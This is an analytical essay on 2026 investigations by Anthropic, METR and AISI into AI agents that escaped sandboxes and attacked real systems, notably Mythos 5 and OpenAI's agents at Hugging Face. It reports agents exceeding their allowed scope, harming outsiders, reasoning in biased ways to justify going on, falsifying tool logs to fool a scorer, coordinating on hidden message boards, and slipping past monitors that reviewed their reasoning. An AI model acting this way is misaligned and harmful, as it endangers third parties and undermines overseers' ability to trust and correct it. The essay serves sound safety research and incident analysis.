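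### What Mythos 5 could recognise

The researchers showed each tool call's output from the Mythos 5 run, on its own, to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not raise the question. So the model could recognise the signs, but something about its situation during the run stopped it from doing so.

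Some of that gap may be reasonable. The copies were answering a direct question, while Mythos 5 was getting on with a task, although leaving out the 27% hardly changes the comparison. The copies also saw each output without the earlier context, which included the assurance that there was no internet access. Anyone given that assurance should need more convincing, but not without limit. For each piece of evidence,

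odds of real after = odds of real before × P(evidence | real) / P(evidence | simulated)

Suppose the model starts 99% sure it is in a simulation, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent pieces would change the odds of being on the real internet from 1:99 to 243:99, or about 71%. The pieces were not fully independent, since a good enough replica would produce all of them. Still, the run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it was on was real.

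Mythos 5's answers to questions moved away from the evidence. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in about 88% of its answers. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went out at about action 1,400. It then jumped to about 40% after the system compacted the record, condensing earlier text to save space, for the second time. The share had fallen after the first compaction, so compaction does not reliably correct a model, but the later jump suggests that the accumulated text had helped sustain the belief.

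Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% ordinarily). When it conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1–2%.

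Anthropic calls this pattern biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions. The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but they note that some of its answers contradicted each other, so at least one of each contradictory pair could not have been an honest report of its beliefs.

### Changing the evidence

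A model can hold a badly supported belief that isn't the cause of its actions. To test whether the belief affected what Mythos 5 did, the researchers added details to the record that made the outside systems look more real, then re-ran the model for five turns from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took harmful actions stayed near 45%. From an earlier point, when it was only exploring, it went outside its sandbox in roughly 74% to 89% of re-runs, however the researchers edited the evidence. In one re-run, it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

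When the researchers made a more explicit edit, adding a line that identified the host as live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these re-runs, it searched for a simulated way to publish it.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the record, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic attributes this to momentum, a tendency to continue a course of action because it has already begun, and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

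Recency might also explain the decline. A model may give most weight to whatever it read last, in which case three turns of harmless activity would have weakened the reminder just as much. If the intervening turns came from the original run, they show an agent carrying on as though nobody had said anything, and Mythos 5 might have inferred that the reminder didn't apply. Whatever the cause, an instruction given to an agent once can stop working within a few steps.

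### Whether the cues were too weak

It is tempting to conclude from the steady 45% that the belief in a simulation did no work, and that Mythos 5 would have attacked anyway. The experiment does not establish this, because the researchers edited the evidence and not the belief. Suppose a model goes ahead when

p × H < B

where p is the probability it gives to the systems being real, H is how bad it considers a real attack, and B is the value it places on finishing. If H is 1.25 times B, the model stops only when p exceeds 80%. A cue that raised p from 5% to 40% would change what it wrote and leave its conduct alone, even though its belief was what let it continue. The 88% cannot exclude this, because a model that thinks the target 40% likely to be real and one that thinks it 95% likely can both write that it may be real.

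The drop to 0% after the blunt notice is what one would expect if the belief mattered. But the notice may also have made the route seem less useful. A real registry would not obviously help solve a simulated exercise, so a model that cared only about the flag might also have abandoned the route and looked for a simulated one. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell Mythos 5 that the registry is real and that the fictional company does install packages from it. The harm to others would then be the only reason not to publish.

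A third account fits the results better than either simple one. The drive to finish the task may have helped produce the belief, which then permitted the action. Mythos 5 would then explain away ordinary signs that the situation was real when it could, and stop when a notice was too clear to explain away. On this account, the July explanation correctly identified the belief as a cause but missed the drive that helped produce it. The model could still have been sincere, since people also come to believe what suits them.

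The charge of recklessness doesn't depend on settling this. Anthropic uses the word for a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when doing so could cause harm. A 40% chance of spreading malicious software to strangers should be enough to stop anyone, so a model that stopped only at 80% would be reckless.

There is also evidence that stronger cues do not always help. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI tests that deliberately allowed internet access. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, AISI told the model that a real person was on the other side, and the rate of attack did not fall.

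### Two models that answered to different cues

The same methods gave quite different results for the other two models that the researchers studied in depth.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | Edit with little or no effect | Edit that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs that the systems were real: harmful actions stayed near 45% | Unambiguous notice: 0% by the planned route |
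| Internal research model | Simulated, after testing the question | Neutral words placed in its reasoning: stopped in 14% of re-runs | A statement in its reasoning that the target was real: stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A record showing a long-established business: 69% to 67% engaged the target | A ban on access from the operator: 0% |

The internal research model took the question of whether its environment was real much more seriously than Mythos 5 did. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens on the question and ran tests, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. While investigating, it labelled 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% when a separate copy judged the same items one at a time. When asked afterwards whether it had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time, while Mythos 5 was far less willing to do so.

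In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that this model recognised a real company late in the run and stopped by itself. Re-runs from the same point suggest that this was luck, and that the single transcript was weak evidence about the model's character. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the re-runs. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

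The evidence that the belief caused the behaviour is better for this model. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, the model stopped in every re-run. When they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated, it stopped in none. This method comes closer to setting the belief directly than adding certificates to a tool's output does, though the model may partly have been keeping its actions consistent with the opening it was given.

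Correcting the model's false belief did not make it give up the exercise. When shown only unambiguous evidence that the environment was real, it attacked nothing, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. But when the researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The blocked task therefore seems to have been a large part of the reason for its behavior, as in the fictional test network.

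Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real, saying so 89% of the time when asked. It also said 75% of the time that the model was authorised to access the system, and it seems to have assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Evidence that the company was an established business therefore made no noticeable difference. A banner on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut engagement from 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading without altering anything.

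Anthropic infers that the attack depended on the model believing it was authorised. That is plausible, but a banner forbidding access also adds a new prohibition, and the model may have obeyed it without changing its belief about authorisation. A better test would state that the company had no connection with the exercise, without forbidding access. The samples also look small. The published percentages match 48 re-runs per condition, which would give the two-point drop for the business record a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

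When the researchers asked who had granted permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not. The question largely suggested that answer. The replies show that the model could apply the right standard when somebody raised it, but its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of re-runs.

### What the activations added

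Anthropic searched Mythos 5's activations for a belief that the model was not writing down. The template lens found representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text called the environment a simulation, the NLA's explanations indicated that it was real. In one case, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA's explanation described a real one.

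Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not reflect its internal state. That assessment seems right. The 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate for exercises where the environment really was simulated, since an NLA might describe any convincing web page as real. An activation can also represent how a page looks without representing a settled view about whether the page is genuine.

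The researchers then applied NLAs to answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. They found a stable signal of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 responses (4%), where the NLA produced explanations such as "building a justification for continuing". They note that this signal may be benign, because the model was writing an argument for continuing in these responses and the NLA may only have been describing that text.

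Anthropic compared the internal research model's responses when it continued with its task and when it stopped. In 225 responses, the model answered a question about real targets by saying that it would not proceed against them, but in 210 of these it then continued with its task. Ten of the 210 contained a rationalisation signal, while responses in which the model accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop contained no reliable signal. If the comparison rested on the remaining 15 responses, it is weak evidence, because at a rate of ten in 210, 15 responses would contain no signal about 48% of the time by chance.

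### Which monitors would have caught the attacks

Anthropic also replayed the three transcripts through several of its existing safeguards. Its cyber classifiers block hacking by ordinary users, Claude Code's auto mode checks an agent's actions before they run, and an offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards.

| Check | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, on actions alone | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
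| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged, because the model wrote about the harm | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack |

The cyber classifiers appear to perform best, but they detect hacking rather than departures from instructions. They flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet, when the exercise required attacks. Anthropic leaves them out of security exercises for this reason. Auto mode, by contrast, mostly let the research model's attack through because it looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

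The offline monitor would probably have missed the worst of the three incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and the activity therefore permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions, up from about 1%. AISI saw a similar effect when a later OpenAI model checked GPT-6 Astra's violations. Biased reasoning can therefore lead a model to act and also make the action seem acceptable to whoever reviews the record.

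Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve this. The monitor flagged the research model's attack only because the model had written about the harm in its reasoning, and flagged nothing in the actions themselves. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raised an alarm, though this would also produce more false alarms. Anthropic also reports that the live monitors it built after the July disclosure reliably catch these attacks. That is expected, since the company designed them with such escapes in mind, and it is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind.

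### The search for causes in training

Knowing why Mythos 5 acted as it did does not explain what in its training made it likely to act that way. Anthropic searched for the source of the model's biased reasoning and did not find a single one.

The researchers first looked for similar reasoning in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. A classifier flagged mild cases in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. The most common was a decision to take a forbidden shortcut because the tests would not check for it. Reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused by saying nothing was real were far rarer, at about 0.025% of episodes. They clustered in computer tasks whose intended solution was missing because of a flaw. The websites in those tasks were fake, so the model was right that it was in a simulation. Anthropic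 suggests that the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. Another possibility is that it learned that conduct in a simulation doesn't matter.

These rates did not rise during training, so the researchers doubt that training directly rewarded such reasoning. This is moderate evidence at best, because a classifier can count only the excuses that a model writes down. Anthropic had discovered in the spring that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, which can teach a model to stop writing down its excuses. If that affected these runs, a steady or falling rate would be less reassuring.

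The scores for biased reasoning do not closely match the rates of harm either. In simulated tests, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), slightly better than older models such as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Yet in a replica of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6 and 22% for Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 must have differed from them in some other way, perhaps by being more reckless or simply more skilled at carrying out a bad idea.

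Comparing two branches of training is more informative. Both started from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's training that had an average score of 5.2. One branch received more "alignment environments", which include tasks that a legitimate obstacle has made impossible and that reward the model only for accepting failure. That branch ended at 2.8, while the other, the released Mythos 5, ended at 4.1. Anthropic had tried early versions of these environments in one version of Mythos 5 but left them out of the version it released. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Training also penalized the released version for unnecessary clarifying questions, which might have discouraged it from checking whether a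 target was in scope.

Flawed training environments are another possible cause. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model escaped its sandbox and attacked outside systems. In a simplified version of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a model trained this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models, including Mythos 5, ever did. Training on environments that allow cheating can therefore produce this sort of conduct. This doesn't establish that it produced Mythos 5's conduct, and Anthropic claims only that flawed environments were probably part of the cause.

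Anthropic was more definite when it traced Claude's blackmail of fictional executives to internet text about manipulative AI systems. But the success of its retraining leaves the cause unproven, as the comparison of the two branches does, because retraining can work whatever caused the behavior. To test this explanation, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the suspect texts, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Anthropic's statement that it found no single cause for Mythos 5's behavior may reflect a more careful inquiry as much as a harder case.

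### Newer models and METR's inquiry

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs in the replica of the exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. In each of those runs, the model had written that the environment was simulated. This was true, so the test cannot show what the two models would do if they mistook the real internet for a simulation. The automated auditor was also trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised every rate.

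Anthropic's Siren tests, published on 24 November, avoid part of this problem by measuring conduct that is improper whatever the model believes about its surroundings. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes routine maintenance tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful files or login details left outside. Mythos 5 misused these in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and four newer models in 0.6% to 1.6%. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) cautions that these figures do not estimate how often such misuse occurs in everyday use.

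With six written rules in their instructions, all the models left their sandboxes less often, by 68% to 96%, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter of cases. The missing boundary in the prompt therefore explains only part of Mythos 5's behavior. The newer models also wrote that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers do not know whether the newer models improved because of training or because they suspected a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic says such suspicion makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict.

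Almost everything known so far about the reasons for the July incidents comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. But Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, and it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks. It gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who were allowed to share confidential information. With this access, METR could repeat the re-runs with different edits and look for cases that Anthropic had missed in its own searches.

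No findings from the inquiry into the attacks appear to have come out by late November 2026, and METR's other work on Anthropic that autumn does not fill the gap. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the company's internal August report. Its terms let Anthropic veto publication, although METR made no redactions at Anthropic's request. A longer METR report in November covered the use of AI in Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the inquiry. Two sets of investigators have already examined Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's tests, where the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and an independent analysis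 by AISI (2026) both came out on 23 October.

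## Outside investigators and routine monitoring

Anthropic trained the models whose attacks it investigated, so readers had to trust it to look for unwelcome explanations. Two other inquiries from 2026 were more independent. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. AISI examined the attack by Mythos 5 during AISI's own tests. AISI had not helped train the model, but it had designed the exercise in which the model went wrong.

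### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

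OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

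Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain what the agents did. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR saw none that concluded it was an intended part of the exercise. One agent justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none that did so.

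They did respect some limits, however. One agent refused to join because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another blocked a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. The same agent had found the login details for Hugging Face and the first way into its servers.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR thinks the agents were more interested in learning how the scorer worked than in stealing the answers. Its best evidence is that they hardly needed the answers. Soon after the message board opened, they had worked out how to derive the flag for any task. They held back from using this method because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got the flag in an unintended way. This belief gave them little use for an answer key but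 a strong reason to look for records showing how the scorer operates, which they hoped to find at Hugging Face.

As far as METR could tell, the belief was false. OpenAI was not running a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had derived.

METR also had an AI model label the motives expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When it had to pick a primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

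These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. METR had no time to check the labels, and it notes that an agent might want other agents' transcripts in order to learn about the scorer. The labels also record what agents wrote, and an agent that mentions four motives may have needed only one of them, or may have joined because all the other agents had.

The leading coordinator's next actions offer a little more support. It sent other agents to look for a possible link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs it had to break into. They found none, and it appeared to stop pursuing the idea. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.

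Investigators could have tested METR's explanation by restarting agents from a point before the attack and telling them that the scorer checks only the flag. If METR is right, most would submit the flag and not attack Hugging Face. A second experiment could leave the agents' belief about the scorer unchanged but remove the message board, to see how much their behavior depended on the example of other agents. METR could not run either experiment on the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either. METR's account of the motive is therefore a good inference from what the agents knew and wrote, but it has not been verified by re-running them.

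The inquiry also did not establish why the agents were inclined to help each other. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but following this up was outside the agreed scope.

### Records that the agents had falsified

The imagined scorer gave the agents a reason to tamper with their own records. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in doing so, or about 50% under a looser definition. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent falsified the log of what happened when it used a tool.

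All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. It looked for subtler cases and found none, but acknowledges that successful tampering might leave no evidence. Its search also missed some of the obvious cases, including one in the transcript of the agent that founded the message board. METR found no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts, although many tried.

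Agents almost always described this as a way to fool the scorer, and very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. For an investigator, though, a log that an agent altered to get a higher score is as unreliable as evidence as one it altered to avoid blame.

METR searched for agents trying to manipulate their chains of thought to impress the scorer and found none, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that reasoning. One explanation METR considers is that OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so the agents may have learned that nobody scores it. If so, OpenAI's effort to avoid this training preserved the most useful evidence in the case.

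Missing records were a more ordinary problem. To check how complete its transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It succeeded for 99. This is reassuring, but with a sample of 100, agents missing from the transcripts could still have written as many as about 5% of the messages.

During its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. METR didn't learn that agents had falsified tool records until its third visit, when it received the fuller set. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, and if METR had written its report after that, it would have treated the logs as genuine.

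### An AI model reading about its own kind

Most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens, and nobody could have read them all in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large part of the data while preparing a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and expects that others remain.

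The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen login details to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst failed to say plainly that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the episode suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had got approval from other agents on the message board.

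An analyst with this bias accepts an agent's excuses, so it will describe the agent's motives too generously and will probably report too little deception. METR says this bias may have affected the anecdotes in its own report.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. It also worried that reading so much about cooperation between agents might encourage the model to cover for them. A different company's model might have missed different things, and people could then have concentrated on the cases where the two models' labels disagreed.

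### How independent the inquiry was

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with METR. The questions covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the benchmark. The investigation did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not cover the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

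OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms. It limited verbatim extracts from the chains of thought to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

Critics objected that a report is not independent if its subject can edit it. They pointed out that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back, and some wanted a law forcing companies to admit neutral investigators, as airlines must after a crash. Others thought METR should have refused a review period that began after the agents had started to communicate. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

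METR concedes part of this. It says it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its claims. But OpenAI twice brought the team back and supplied data that made the report more damaging, including the evidence of falsified records, which a company interested only in a favourable report had no reason to do. The narrow scope is the stronger objection, because even complete candour about one week in July could not establish what had made the agents willing to behave this way.

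### AISI's two reports on Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of two security exercises with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

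AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI lists these conditions and the difficulty of the task among the causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But AISI says other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed for the intended solution. A blocked task may therefore have made the attacks more likely without being necessary for them.

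The August report could not establish whether Mythos 5 knew it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage of the model's reasoning in which it judged that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real". The model still seems to have concluded that the developers on the site were part of the exercise.

AISI later tested how much this belief mattered. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They had the system condense it into the kind of summary that an agent works from after compaction, then added up to 16 statements indicating, indirectly or outright, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Some copies of the model resumed the task for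 up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the outside world. Others answered questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four additions of evidence about the victim, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its conduct did not change. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. The sample is small, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the fall is far too large to be due to chance.

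Anthropic got a different result in its own inquiry, where a blunt notice that a system was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from using its planned route. One difference is that Anthropic's prompts had said there was no internet access, whereas AISI's exercise allowed it, so news that the internet was real contradicted an assumption only in Anthropic's case. The placement of the edits also differed, and nobody has reported trying the same edit in both settings.

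The gap between answers and conduct has two possible explanations. Mythos 5 may have recognised the harm while it was working and gone ahead, or the question may have prompted a judgement that it never made during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found written reasoning about real harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model, so the second explanation remains possible for many runs. They suggest that training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Under either explanation, a model's answer about what is harmful gives an auditor weak evidence of what the model took into account when it acted.

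Five other models also attacked frequently in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Of the seven models tested, only Opus 5.5 did not. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Arguments that favour carrying on

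The researchers also examined Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so its presence is very weak evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent.

The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, all of which they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison. Since it is more capable than some of the Claude models that made fewer such errors, the researchers doubt that it simply reasons badly. They call the pattern motivated reasoning, similar to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and think the motive is probably to finish the task.

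The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was a real person, so most arguments that he was real would have been sound, and bad arguments would naturally be on the other side. A fairer test would use a simulated maintainer and count how often the model argues badly that he is real. AISI also observed that the model claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, which is harder to explain without some bias towards continuing.

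To find out how common the conduct is, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios and tried them on eight models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
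| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same attack count, but their chains of thought suggest different forecasts of their behavior. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would not work, so it might attack in a setting where one would.

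The other low scores also require caution. The newer Claude models suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models behave better or recognise tests better. GPT-6 Astra's score of 32% is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results.

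AISI thinks Mythos 5's chain of thought and its answers to questions cannot establish why it acted as it did. Both come from the model under investigation, and the researchers say it is unclear how anyone could verify them. The researchers needed this text to understand the incident, but to explain the behaviour with confidence they would need experiments on the training process and information about it that they lacked.

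Anthropic, which has that information, published its own analysis after the two groups had shared findings. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, it agrees that the underlying failures are not necessarily specific to security exercises and reflect wider problems with how the model behaves in evaluations. It also says that its internal systems would have flagged the conduct immediately. Anthropic had earlier admitted that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's July attack, but that was a different incident, so the two statements are compatible. Outsiders cannot easily check either statement.

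### What sets off the alarm

Investigations start only after somebody notices a problem, and in both of these cases the first alarm did not come from an agent's reasoning. AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the misconduct began. AISI contained the incident within about an hour, but it had no real-time monitor on the exercise. At OpenAI, the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. The company cleared the shared store and resumed its experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving one another messages again.

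The transcripts would have been more informative, since the agents wrote openly about finding a message board and about cheating, but there is too much text to read it all closely. METR's $400,000 of model use comes to roughly $300 per transcript, although it also paid for work on the messages. No company could spend that much on everything its agents do. A cheap monitor therefore has to choose what a better one reads, and people see only what both monitors pass on.

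AI readers of these logs have the same faults that METR encountered at OpenAI. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already found that agents doing such analysis had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. AI readers can also accept a monitored model's excuses without question, as the experiments with and without the chain of thought showed. Even a reader without these faults would be limited to what the logs contain.

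### Why a log can miss what a program did

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's log usually records one action at a time. If an agent runs a script that reads private keys and sends them elsewhere, the log shows only the command that ran the script, not the files it opened or the computers it contacted. The agent may not have this information either, since someone else may have written the script. Some providers also encrypt the model's reasoning, so a reader of the log sees only the actions.

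AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated environment and records the operating system requests and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. It then applies fixed rules to detect forbidden events, such as reading a secret key. These rules always give the same result for the same events, and text planted in a web page cannot stop them from raising an alarm.

The researchers tried this on 77 tasks, running each three times with each of three models. They looked at tasks where all three runs had passed the usual tests of the result. In 18% of these cases the agent had done things unrelated to the task, in 7% it had read the files used for grading, and in 17% it had not used the guidance supplied with the task. A customer who checked only the finished work would not have seen these behaviors.

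In a separate test, general rules caught four of five kinds of attack hidden in instructions for the agent, with no false alarms in 50 runs. With only 50 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, so a large company would need a much longer trial before relying on the rules.

A record like this would help detect the kind of falsification METR found, because it does not depend on what the agent's tools report. But it only works if the agent can't tamper with the recorder. AgentSpy collects its data inside the isolated environment, so an agent that gained full control of that environment could presumably interfere with the recording.

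The system record also doesn't show why an agent acted. Bühler and colleagues mention a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the right data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website without permission. The agent did this to get a web address that its browser tool could cite, but the record would show only an unauthorised upload, which might suggest theft. Somebody had to connect the upload with the agent's reasoning and its task to find this out.

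### What a root-cause investigation would need

In July 2026, before its work at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of this kind. Six of the seven questions in the Hugging Face inquiry resemble ones in the proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, about the benchmark. The inquiry's scope left out three other topics from the proposal: whether an incident is part of a pattern, whether the agents would do more serious harm in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour and could correct it.

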